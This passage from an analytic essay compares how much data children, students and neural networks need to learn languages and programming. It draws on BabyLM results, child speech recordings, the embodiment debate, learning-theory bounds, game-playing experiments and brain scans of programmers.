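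| Version of the code | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 64% | 45% |
| Meaningless names | 39% | 64% | 44% |
| Misleading names | 38% | 52% | 34% |
| Rearranged control flow | 34% | 57% | 38% |
| New names and rearranged control flow | 31% | 56% | 33% |

Misleading names hurt both models much more than they hurt the students. The models had apparently learned to rely on what a name suggests the code does, which usually works but can fail when names are unfamiliar or have changed meaning. The most experienced students scored higher with misleading names than with the original ones, but that group was small, so this may be chance.

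Neither the students nor the models practised between attempts, so the experiment can't show how many samples either group needs to learn the task. All seven models were small, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, and five scored below the students on the original code. The computer science students correctly predicted the output of functions of fewer than 15 lines only 40% of the time, so people reach a fairly modest level of skill at this task from their small amounts of training data.

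### What learning a language would add

Learning a programming language is somewhat like learning these games. Earthborne Rangers comes with a rulebook, much as a language comes with a manual, and players can know the rules without being able to use them well. In ARC-AGI-3, players press a button to find out what it does, much as someone learning a language runs a line of code to see what happens.

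But there is far more to learn in a programming language than in most of these games. The semester course in Lisp had about 200 rules, and professional programmers also have to know libraries. EBR-bench repeats the same opening segment ten times, while a programmer has to write programs that nobody has written before. The games are also deliberately unfamiliar, so players can't use much of what they already know. Someone moving from Java to C# can use nearly all of what they know, and so can a model.

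None of these tests measures what the learner remembers weeks later. ARC Prize's sessions lasted 90 minutes, and Epoch AI didn't bring its players back for another game after a month away. A programmer who learns a language is expected to use it again without rereading the whole manual. To test this, researchers could teach people and models a new language, take away the manual and all notes for a month, and then set new problems. The people would have forgotten some of the language, while a model that had learned it by changing its weights would do as well as it did on the first day.

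## Does a lifetime of language and bodily experience make up the difference?

Someone who starts a programming course at 20 may already have heard and read 200 million words. Networks trained on 100 million words learn a lot of English grammar, but they can't reliably learn a new task from examples in their input, which programming students do all the time. Bodily experience may supply some of what these networks lack. But some programmers are blind and others are deaf, so neither sight nor hearing can be essential.

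### Counting the words

The lifetime estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, the total by the age of 18 is

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

Recordings from homes support the hourly figure. For *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded video and audio in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over roughly the first 1,000 days of a child's life. One child, called Coral, was surrounded by about 10 million words a year, close to the 11.7 million that Patel's rate would give.

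Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear between about 100,000 and a million words a month. A keen reader might add 10 million words a year. By these estimates, a 20-year-old has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words.

Not all of this speech is addressed to the child. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children learning English gain much more from speech addressed to them than from speech they overhear. But it also cites a study of the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, whose children hear very little speech addressed to them.

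The table compares these totals with models trained on 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens, again assuming four tokens to three words.

| Person | Words | Tokens | Ratio, 10-trillion-token model | Ratio, 100-trillion-token model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, upper bound | 60 million | 80 million | 125,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 20-year-old, lower bound | 30 million | 40 million | 250,000 | 2,500,000 |
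| 18-year-old at Patel's rate | 210 million | 280 million | 36,000 | 360,000 |
| 20-year-old, upper bound | 400 million | 530 million | 19,000 | 190,000 |

Patel describes the gap as "close to a million fold". At Patel's own hourly rate, a gap that large would require a model trained on well over 100 trillion tokens. In 2023, Frank found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude between people and models trained on 0.5 to 1 trillion tokens. The ratio has since grown because developers use more data, so it is weak evidence of whether networks have become better or worse learners.

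### Networks with a child's supply of words

Researchers can train a network on as few words as a person gets. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits models to 100 million words, or to 10 million in a harder category. Bazin and colleagues say that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a point of grammar, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

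| Learner | Training words | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (design from 2019) | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual people | | about 90% |
| People's answers pooled | | 96% |

GPT-BERT, the best model in Bazin and colleagues' review, learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in blanks. Training it on ten times as much text raised its score by only five points. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that some of the small models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which had trained on trillions of tokens. Most of a modern corpus therefore seems unnecessary for learning the kind of grammar BLiMP tests.

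The small models did much worse on constructions that linguists consider especially hard to learn from examples. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions. It scored barely above chance on forming questions, and training on more text didn't help.

These networks can't make much use of a manual, which is a bigger difference for someone learning to program. Charpentier and colleagues found that the models had trained on too little text for in-context learning to work reliably. They cite evidence that the parts of a network responsible for in-context learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A student who has heard or read 200 million words can read about a loop and then write one, but developers have so far had to train a network on at least ten times as much text, and usually far more, to get it to do the same.

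The threshold probably depends on the kind of data as well as the amount. The model mentioned earlier, which was trained on randomly generated languages, learned to pick up new ones in context because every training sequence required it to. Ordinary text seldom requires a network to work out new rules from scratch.

BabyLM models also have an advantage over children because they can go through their text up to ten times, so a model with a 100-million-word corpus can process up to a billion words. Children hear each conversation once, although they may replay it in memory.

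In one experiment that Bazin and colleagues review, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of speech between parents and children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on 4.3 million words from an encyclopedia. In another, a more child-like mixture helped. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the networks and children learn in different ways. The equal scores could also mean that speech to children is useful mainly for learning what words refer to, which BLiMP doesn't test.

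### A network that hears what one baby hears

*Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, August 2026) reports that infants learn language much more efficiently than AI does. It summarises interviews from *MIT Technology Review* and describes no new experiment. Its main figure comes from Frank, who says toddlers start producing sentences after taking in about 10 to 30 million words. Frank says that if you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, "you get a nonsense generator". The BabyLM scores don't contradict this, because recognising the better of two sentences is easier than writing a sensible one.

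Raviv and colleagues made a much closer comparison by training a separate network on the speech around each of eight children. The networks started with random weights and had no list of sounds or words. Each network received the speech in the order its child had heard it, one day at a time.

The first part of the network cut the sound into 20-millisecond slices and learned to sort them into 512 types. The second part learned to predict each slice's type from the types before it. As it improved, it could confidently predict some sequences from beginning to end, and many of these were words. The researchers counted a word as learned once the network had predicted it correctly at least 15 times in different contexts.

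By about 15 months of simulated time, Coral's network could distinguish 38 of the 39 basic sounds of English. By 24 months, it had learned nearly all of the 649 words on a standard checklist and thousands of words in total. Coral's parents reported that Coral understood 97 of the checklist words at 12 months, and the researchers estimated from their curve that Coral understood 632 by 24 months.

The network learned hardly any words when it was trained on each day's speech only one to five times. It needed 25 to 30 exposures, most of them replays of recent days, which the researchers compare to the brain going over memories during sleep. At 10 million words of speech a year, that makes 250 to 300 million words a year, counting repeats. The BabyLM organisers, however, consider dozens of repetitions implausible for a child.

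Reducing the speech was even more damaging. With 30% of each day's recordings, the network had learned 80 checklist words by 24 months, and with 10% it had learned none. But 10% of Coral's supply is about a million words a year, close to Frank's lower bound for real children, who do learn to talk. On that comparison, children still learn from much less speech than the network does. (It might have done better with more replay, or with settings chosen for a smaller supply.)

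The researchers also helped the networks by replacing the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech and by adjusting the learning rate, the amount of replay and the frequency of updates separately for each child. According to *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article about the version published in *Science*, networks with identical settings learned at almost the same pace even though the children didn't. So the close match to each child's timing depended a lot on those adjustments.

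Most importantly, the networks learned only what words sound like. A network that can predict the last part of "cup" knows nothing about cups.

### The case for a body

The embodiment thesis starts from this limitation. By the time children learn the word "cup", they have seen cups, drunk from them and probably dropped a few. They already know a lot about cups and only have to attach the word. A model trained on text has to infer all of this from sentences, and writers rarely mention that a cup falls when you let go of it, because readers already know.

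The same argument applies to actions. Children put toys in a box one at a time until none are left, years before they see a loop in a program. If the thesis is right, a programming manual mostly names things the student can already do. The student's K, in the earlier notation, includes a great deal of relevant experience that a word count leaves out.

Frank's possible explanations for the gap include sensory experience, what evolution has built in, and the way adults talk to children. The psychologist Caroline Rowland emphasises action more. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, Rowland says AI systems process data "but children really live it". Children crawl towards new toys and point at things that interest them, so they partly choose what they learn next. Rowland and colleagues set out this view in a theoretical paper, according to the Max Planck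 Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*.

The thesis can be tested. If it is right, pictures or physical experience should help a network that has little text, and people who lack one of the senses should need more examples to learn some things, unless another sense can provide the same knowledge.

### Turning sights and sounds into tokens

Patel estimates that sensory experience up to adulthood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. That would reduce the gap with a model trained on 10 trillion tokens to a factor of between about ten and a thousand. But seeing has no natural unit, so the estimate depends on how one divides the experience into tokens.

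A common method for images is to divide each one into small squares and treat every square as a token. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels makes 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. For sound, the 20-millisecond slices that Raviv and colleagues used make 50 tokens a second. A person who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 378 million seconds by the age of 18, which gives these totals:

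| What is counted | Tokens per second | Total by age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Words, at 2,000 an hour | 0.74 | 280 million |
| All sound, in 20-millisecond slices | 50 | 19 billion |
| One small image a second | 196 | 74 billion |
| 24 small images a second | 4,704 | 1.8 trillion |
| 24 images a second, four times as wide and high | 75,264 | 28 trillion |

The first and last rows describe the same childhood. The last row is as large as the training set of many leading models, so by that count there is no gap. By the first row's count, the ratio is in the tens of thousands.

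These tokens aren't equally informative. Two images taken a twenty-fourth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a square in the middle of a blank wall gives the viewer no information. The count for speech also depends on whether the tokens are text or sound. Raviv and colleagues' largest collection, about 6,600 hours and 27 million words, comes to 36 million text tokens but 1.2 billion slices of sound.

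A better measure would be how much each new token surprises the learner, because a learner gains almost nothing from a token it could have predicted with near certainty. Most of the tokens in the last row are that predictable, but so is a lot of text, and nobody knows how predictable the world looks to a two-year-old. We therefore can't tell from the table whether sensory experience closes the gap.

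### What pictures add to a small corpus

Networks can learn some word meanings from what one child sees and hears. In a 2024 experiment, researchers recorded a baby's surroundings with a camera on the baby's head, then trained a simple network on individual video frames and transcripts of what people were saying at the time. The recordings contained about 250,000 words, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*. (The magazine calls these "different" words, but the number must be the total, since no baby hears that many different ones.) Coral heard that many words in about nine days.

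The network learned to match some words to pictures of everyday objects, such as a ball or a crib. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* reports that it confused hands with sand because most of the frames paired with the word "hand" came from the beach. Evan Kidd, a language researcher who commented on the study, called the results "existence proofs", meaning that they show one way children might learn words but don't show that children learn that way.

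This was still far less language than Coral's network needed. Given 10% of the recordings, or about two million words over two years, that network learned none of the words on the checklist. But it had to find the words in a stream of sound, while the head-camera network received a transcript with the words already separated. The difference between the networks may therefore be due more to the difficulty of hearing words than to the value of pictures.

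BabyLM tests this more directly by comparing models trained on text alone with models trained on text and pictures. In 2025, both kinds could use up to 100 million words. In the organisers' text-and-picture dataset, half the words were captions for 2.9 million images. Another category let a larger model give feedback on what the small one wrote, loosely imitating a parent. The table shows the average scores that Charpentier and colleagues report for language tasks.

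| Learned from | Model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-BERT, best version | 63.0 |
| Text | GPT-2 | 55.4 |
| Text and pictures | Flamingo | 55.8 |
| Text and pictures | GIT | 54.7 |
| Text and pictures | BitMar | 49.0 |
| Text and feedback | BLM | 54.4 |
| Text and feedback | GPT-2 with corrections | 54.1 |

Neither pictures nor feedback made a visible difference. GPT-2 did slightly worse when a larger model corrected its writing, and switching to the GPT-BERT design helped far more than adding millions of images. A paper in *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* also found that models combining text and pictures underperformed on language-only tests. The paper describes an attempt to recover the lost ability by averaging these models' weights with those of text-only models.

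The competition also tested common sense, which pictures might be expected to teach better than grammar. Guessing scores 50% on this test, and models in every category, including those trained with pictures, scored below 60%. This supports one part of the embodiment thesis, since the words a child receives don't seem to contain enough information to teach a network how the everyday world works, but adding captioned photographs didn't supply what was missing.

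Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience, though, because nothing in them moves and the model can't pick anything up. The organisers' models also had to use an image-processing network whose weights stayed fixed, and Charpentier and colleagues accept that this may have limited the models' performance. Only one team entered the picture category in 2025. BabyLM (2026) merged it and the feedback category into the main competition for 2026.

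### Robots

Robots can act as well as see, so they should be a better test of the thesis. Agarwal (2026) reports in *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language* that a virtual robot learned language twice as fast when researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology gave it a form of curiosity. It also took playful detours and made toddler-like grammatical mistakes. The experiment is evidence that choosing one's own practice helps, but it can't show whether having a body helps if the robot had the same simulated body with and without curiosity.

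Researchers could isolate the contribution of bodily experience by training two copies of a model on the same text and giving one of them a robot's experience as well. They would then count how many examples each copy needed to learn a new text-only task, such as writing programs in MoonBit.

Patel uses robots to argue that AI learns inefficiently. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for AI to control robots in complex, open-ended tasks. This example fits the embodiment thesis fairly well, because the person has spent decades reaching for things and draws directly on that experience to move the arm. It is much less clear that this experience helps people learn Python.

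### Blind, deaf and deafblind people

Patel's main objection to counting sensory data is that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. If billions of visual tokens made people capable, missing them should have a large effect. According to the table of sensory tokens, someone born blind would miss about 80% of all sound and image tokens at one image a second, and 99% at 24 images a second.

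This is a strong argument against adding visual tokens to words as if the two were equally useful, but a weaker one against the thesis that people need a body. A blind child learns about cups by holding them and about rooms by walking through them, and can discover by touch that a full box can't hold any more. Patel's examples don't rule out the possibility that sight and touch can each teach most of what matters, so that a person could do without either one but not both.

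Deafblind people are a harder test, since they lack the two senses that contribute most to the table. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. From the age of six, she learned words that a teacher spelled into her hand, and she later earned a university degree. A defender of embodiment can point out that, in her best-known account, she understood the word "water" when her teacher spelled it into one hand while water ran over the other. She had also had 19 months of sight and hearing, so she did not learn everything through touch.

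Even so, touch gave her much less information than sight provides, and almost everything she later learned about history or distant countries must have come through language. Her case suggests that a modest amount of physical experience can support a great deal of learning from words. If so, networks might need only a little of the right kind of experience, rather than a lifetime of video.

Patel also argues that deaf people who communicate through signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This may be true of some, particularly if their families don't sign. But a deaf child of fluent signers is surrounded by language all day, and signs should count as much as spoken words. Deaf children who have little access to speech or sign in their early years often have lasting difficulties with language, which suggests that the amount and timing of language matter a lot.

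These cases also don't measure sample efficiency, because they show what people can eventually do but not how many examples they needed. Two adults could reach the same level even if one had needed three times as much explanation. To test the thesis properly, researchers would have to count how many exercises blind and sighted beginners need to learn the same programming rules, using materials equally accessible to both groups.

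### What a body could teach about programming

Programmers often think about code in spatial or mechanical terms. They picture a variable as a box that holds a value, a list as a row of pigeonholes, and the computer as a reader who moves down the page and sometimes jumps back to an earlier line. Teachers have used this way of thinking for decades. In the educational language Logo, children write instructions that steer a turtle around a screen, and they can check a program by walking the route themselves.

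These images can also mislead. Consider three lines of Python:

```
a = [1, 2]
b = a
b.append(3)
```

After the second line, `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so adding 3 to `b` also changes `a` to `[1, 2, 3]`. A learner can predict this by picturing the names as labels tied to one object. If the learner pictures them as boxes instead, the second line seems to put a copy of the list into `b`, and adding 3 to it should leave `a` alone. Physical experience provides both images but no way to choose between them, so, like any other prior, it helps only when it fits the language.

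Corbett and Anderson's formula for learning Lisp rules gives a rough idea of how much such prior understanding could help. Suppose, very generously, that bodily experience accounts for all of p, the chance that a student knows a rule before using it. Setting p to zero then shows how many more times students without that experience would need to use a rule to have a 95% chance of knowing it.

| Rule and students | Uses needed | Uses needed if p were zero |
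|---|---|---|
| Average rule, stronger students | 3 | 4 |
| Average rule, weaker students | 4 | 5 |
| Building new lists, stronger students | 7 | 7 |
| Building new lists, weaker students | 12 | 13 |

Without any of that knowledge, students would need at most one extra use of each rule to learn it. Bodily experience could matter much more if it also raised t, the chance of learning a rule at each use, by making each exercise or explanation easier to understand. But the effect would have to be huge to explain the gap with neural networks. Students without that experience would need a hundred times as many uses of an average rule only if t fell from about a half to below 1%.

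In the Python course, a test of reasoning about abstract patterns best predicted the quality of students' finished games. Such tests usually consist of shapes, so spatial thinking might matter, but people also solve them by describing the patterns to themselves in words. All the students had decades of physical experience, yet some learned far more than others.

GPT-5.4 solved nearly all of the problems when it worked as a coding agent, although it had gained neither a body nor any more sensory experience. Some of its mistakes in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, such as moving one memory cell too far, do look like ones that a person might avoid with a good mental picture or by tracing the route with a finger.

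Blind programmers work without seeing how code is laid out on a screen. Many use software that reads code aloud or a braille display, and both present a program as a sequence of symbols, much as a language model receives it. These programmers may still form spatial images of the program, based on what they know from touch and movement. But they had that experience before they started learning the language, and they still have to learn its rules from text.

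## How much of the gap comes from what the learner already knows?

People can finish one simple video game in under two minutes without instructions, but they need over 20 minutes when its designers hide everything familiar about how it looks. Knowing one programming language probably reduces the practice needed to learn the next in much the same way. Prior knowledge can therefore explain a lot of the gap between people and networks that start from random weights. It explains less well why a pretrained model, already trained on code in dozens of languages, still needs so many examples when developers fine-tune it on another.

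### Why knowledge saves examples

A standard result from learning theory gives a rough idea of the saving. Suppose a learner wants to know which lines of code are valid in a new language. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is right. Each is a complete set of rules that sorts every possible line into valid or invalid. The learner sees random lines with correct labels, crosses out every hypothesis that gets a line wrong, and picks any that remains. It has enough examples if

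m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

- m is the number of examples.
- H is the set of hypotheses, and |H| is how many there are.
- ε is the highest error rate the learner will accept, meaning the share of new lines it misjudges.
- δ is the highest acceptable chance that unlucky examples leave it with a worse error rate than ε.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

A hypothesis with an error rate above ε gets a random line right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m lines right with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them gets all m lines right is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

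Let ε and δ both be 0.05, so that the learner wants to be 95% sure of misjudging no more than 5% of lines. If languages can differ in 40 yes-or-no ways, such as whether statements end in semicolons, a beginner faces 2^40 hypotheses, or about a trillion:

20 × (27.73 + 3.00) ≈ 615 examples

A programmer who knows a similar language might safely assume that 30 of the 40 choices are the same. That leaves 2^10 hypotheses, or 1,024:

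20 × (6.93 + 3.00) ≈ 199 examples

The programmer has already ruled out all but one in a billion of the hypotheses, but this reduces the number of examples needed by only about two-thirds. Each choice settled in advance saves about 14 examples, however many choices remain. A beginner would need a thousand times as many examples as this programmer only if the beginner were unsure of more than 14,000 choices, compared with the programmer's ten.

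Knowledge can also make some hypotheses more likely without ruling any out. If the learner picks the surviving hypothesis with the most prior weight, ln(1/P) replaces ln|H| in the formula, where P is the weight the learner first gave to the right hypothesis. A programmer with misleading experience might give the right rules a weight of only 1 in 2^60. The formula then gives 892 examples, which is more than it gives for the beginner who treats a trillion possibilities as equally likely. A Python programmer who assumes that `==` works the same way in Java has given too little weight to the right version of one rule.

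The formula gives a number of examples that is always enough, but many learners need far fewer. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings. If each setting counts as a hypothesis, the formula gives about 220 billion examples, yet real networks of that size often learn useful things from much less. Their design and training must already favour some settings over others.

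The formula also assumes that the learner only sees random examples. A sentence in a manual can settle a choice without any examples, and someone who can run code might settle ten independent choices with ten well-chosen test programs. The formula also leaves out the work of checking a trillion hypotheses. Recognising valid lines is much easier than writing a program that does what you want.

### Hiding what people know

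The video game comes from Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. The player has to climb ladders, avoid an enemy and spikes, fetch a key and reach a door. The researchers made versions that looked or worked differently but had the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version, and nobody told them the goal.

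| What the researchers changed | Average time in minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangerous things look like coins and ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
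| Plain blocks cover every platform, most of them decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues are hidden at once | over 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players did, so most people had apparently been working out the goal from the pictures. The two most useful assumptions were very general. One was that anything distinct from the background is worth investigating, and the other was that things that look alike behave alike. Dubey and colleagues point out that babies acquire these assumptions within months, long before they can reliably recognise particular objects.

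In the hardest version of the game, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the average covers only those who finished, it understates how hard the game was.

The full game was too hard for a learning agent, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. The agent started with random weights and received a curiosity reward for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict. People finished the small game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when new textures hid what things were. The agent took about 4 million either way. Hiding these cues cut the ratio of the agent's actions to people's from about 1,300 to about 600.

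The other changes mostly didn't affect the agent either. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many actions. Dubey and colleagues think this is because its network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters to every part of the screen. So the agent had a useful assumption built into its design, although it supposedly started with no knowledge.

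If hiding all the cues also slowed people elevenfold in the small game, the ratio would still be over 100. This estimate is very rough because it combines results from two different games. Prior knowledge might also explain part of the remaining factor of 100, since players of the hardest version still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves you left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played earlier versions hundreds of times.

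Knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, a robot and a princess stood on a platform, with rewards hidden elsewhere. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Most programming languages come with cues like these. A beginner who reads English can guess what `print` and `while` do, and an experienced programmer will recognise a loop in almost any language. Whitespace, which is written in invisible characters, has almost none of these cues. Researchers could run the same kind of experiment on code by replacing Python's keywords with random symbols and counting how many more exercises beginners need to learn the language.

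### Giving a program what people know

The opposite experiment is to give a machine some of what people know and see whether it catches up. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a game-playing program built to assume that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that some of them move by themselves or chase others, that things happen when objects touch, and that the game ends when the last object of some kind disappears.

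EMPA writes its theory of a game as a short description in these terms. After each step it updates the probability of every theory:

P(theory | what happened) ∝ P(what happened | theory) × P(theory)

EMPA then plans actions that will either win the game or make two kinds of objects touch for the first time, to see what happens. All theories start with equal weight, so EMPA's knowledge of how games work is in the choice of theories it can consider. Even with only ten kinds of objects, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible theories. With ε and δ at 0.05, the sample formula gives about 1,800 examples for choosing among that many. EMPA can often finish within 1,000 steps because each step can show several objects moving and because it chooses informative collisions.

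Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Each object was a plain coloured square, so the people couldn't guess its role from a picture. The researchers measured efficiency as

(levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

EMPA was within a factor of ten of people's efficiency on 79 games, and it beat them on about two-thirds of all the games. DDQN, a deep-learning program that starts with random weights, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In the game Bait, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to solve two and never solved the other three.

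However, EMPA starts with two large advantages. It receives a list of objects, positions and collisions instead of an image, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize objects. It also expresses its theories in the same description language used to write the games, which is a bit like giving a student a list of every rule a programming language might have. Tsividis and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the approach would work where the real rules fit the program's assumptions less well.

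EMPA's knowledge of objects wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers replaced its deliberate exploration with mostly random moves, or removed several of its planning methods, it failed about as many games as DDQN. DDQN is a weak baseline by current standards, since EfficientZero V2 outscores people at about half of the Atari games after two hours of play.

One commenter on Knoche's essay objected that EMPA isn't a deep-learning program and so has nothing to do with a gap in deep learning. Another replied that it matters because its learning method is ordinary. If ordinary Bayesian updating can match people once it has the right assumptions, people may not need a special learning method. The reply seems right for simple games, where researchers could write the assumptions down, but nobody knows how to write down everything a programmer assumes about code.

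### What programmers bring to code

Brain scans give some idea of which existing abilities people use when they read code. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, scanned 24 people who knew Python and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a picture-based programming language for young children. Participants predicted what a piece of code would do, or solved the same problem written in English sentences.

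Code strongly activated a network that people use for many demanding tasks, including mathematics and holding things in memory, and did so more than the matching sentences. No part of this network seemed to specialise in code. The areas that process language responded only weakly to Python, and no more to ScratchJr than to made-up words.

In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 15 programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. The areas that responded to code overlapped most with those for formal logic, and much less with those for language. A classifier using only the pattern of brain activity could tell whether someone was reading a `for` loop or an `if` statement about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by guessing.

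Liu and colleagues found the activity mainly on the left side of the brain, while Ivanova and colleagues found it on both sides. This may be because they subtracted different things. Liu and colleagues subtracted the response to scrambled code, which left in the activity from reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues subtracted the response to the same problem in English, which removed much of that activity. They also found that the problems themselves mainly activated the left side.

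Experts might have developed these patterns by programming. To test this, Liu and Bedny scanned 22 college students before and after their first Python course (*Learning to Program "Recycles" Preexisting Frontoparietal Population Codes of Logical Algorithms*, 2025). When the students read plain-English descriptions of programs before the course, their reasoning network already responded differently to loops than to conditionals. Some of the same patterns appeared when they read real Python a semester later. The students already understood what it means to repeat something for each item in a list, so they only had to learn how Python expresses it.

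The brain scans can't show whether people are born with the capacity to code, a possibility Marina Bedny raised in *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program* (Rosen, 2025). The students were in college, so they had already spent more than a decade in school and had heard "if" many thousands of times. The scans also don't measure how many examples this prior knowledge saves. Their results do fit those of the Python course described earlier, in which a test of abstract reasoning was the best predictor of how well beginners programmed.

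### What evolution could supply

Some of what people know when they start might come from evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years of data to work with. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold anything like a pretrained network. Patel gives its size as 3 GB, which would be right if each base pair took up a whole byte. But there are only four possible base pairs at each position, so each needs two bits:

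3 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 750 million bytes, or 750 MB

The correction strengthens Patel's argument. Even talkie's 13 billion weights take up 26 GB at 16 bits each, about 35 times the size of the genome, and the largest models take up terabytes. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), so the genome has one bit for every 17,000 of them and can't specify the strength of each one.

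A small genome can still specify how to wire up a brain, how connections should change with experience, and what should feel rewarding. Wiring rules can be very compact. Connecting every point in a 100-by-100 image to every point in another layer of the same size takes 100 million separate weights, while using the same 3-by-3 filter everywhere takes nine. Dubey's agent depended on this kind of rule.

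The sample formula also shows that a few bits of prior knowledge can save many examples. At ε = 0.05, each bit that correctly halves the number of hypotheses saves about 14 examples. If only a millionth of the genome, or 6,000 bits, had this effect for some task, it would save about 83,000 examples. Programming is far too recent for any of those bits to be about Python, so they would have to concern something more general, such as cause and effect or the idea that a procedure has steps.

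Patel accepts much of this and suggests that evolution found good settings and good "loss functions", the measures of error or success that learning tries to improve. The idea comes from the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who thinks the loss functions were the more important discovery. In people, they would include hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for approval.

The evidence is strongest for curiosity. A standard learning agent did not come close to finishing Dubey's small game in 10 million steps, but one rewarded for curiosity finished it in about 4 million. Knoche notes that Agent57, the Atari program that needed decades' worth of play, also relied on rewards for novelty, so curiosity alone can't make a network learn as fast as a person.

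Knoche warns that crediting evolution doesn't explain the gap unless someone also says what the genome specifies and what it does. A curiosity reward may take a few lines of code, but researchers might have to use a lot of computation to rediscover subtler drives. Knoche also reads Byrnes as doubting that innate rewards account for much of the gap. On that view, evolution mainly contributed a better way of learning.

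### Building knowledge into networks

Researchers have also tried to give neural networks useful assumptions before the real training starts. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, did this with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One example is AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They used meta-learning, in which a network practises learning itself:

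1. Pick a random language, with simple rules more likely than complicated ones.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on a few strings from that language.
3. Test the copy on other strings from the same language.
4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy will learn better.

After 25,000 rounds of preparation, the network learned 56 unfamiliar languages from nearly as few examples as a program that did explicit Bayesian reasoning over rules. An identical network without the preparation needed about ten times as many examples. The prepared network took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian program could take up to seven days.

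The benefit nearly disappeared on real language. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words parents had spoken to children, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between. The prepared network scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. A smaller version trained on a thirty-second of the text gained more, scoring 51.2 against 57.4 for its ordinary counterpart. We'd expect this if prior knowledge matters most when data are scarce.

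Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, argue that the network acquired only a good set of starting weights, not a prior. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Tarshish and colleagues trained the network for longer on each new language, it began to memorise the examples and got worse at predicting new strings, which a Bayesian learner normally wouldn't do.

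The original test also counted only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which the network had already seen. Well and colleagues tested longer strings from a language in which each run of As is followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with up to 16 As, the network had a perfect score on the original test. But it correctly predicted where a string should end only up to 38 As, and only up to 45 after 100,000 examples. The Bayesian program had learned the rule itself, which works for any number of As.

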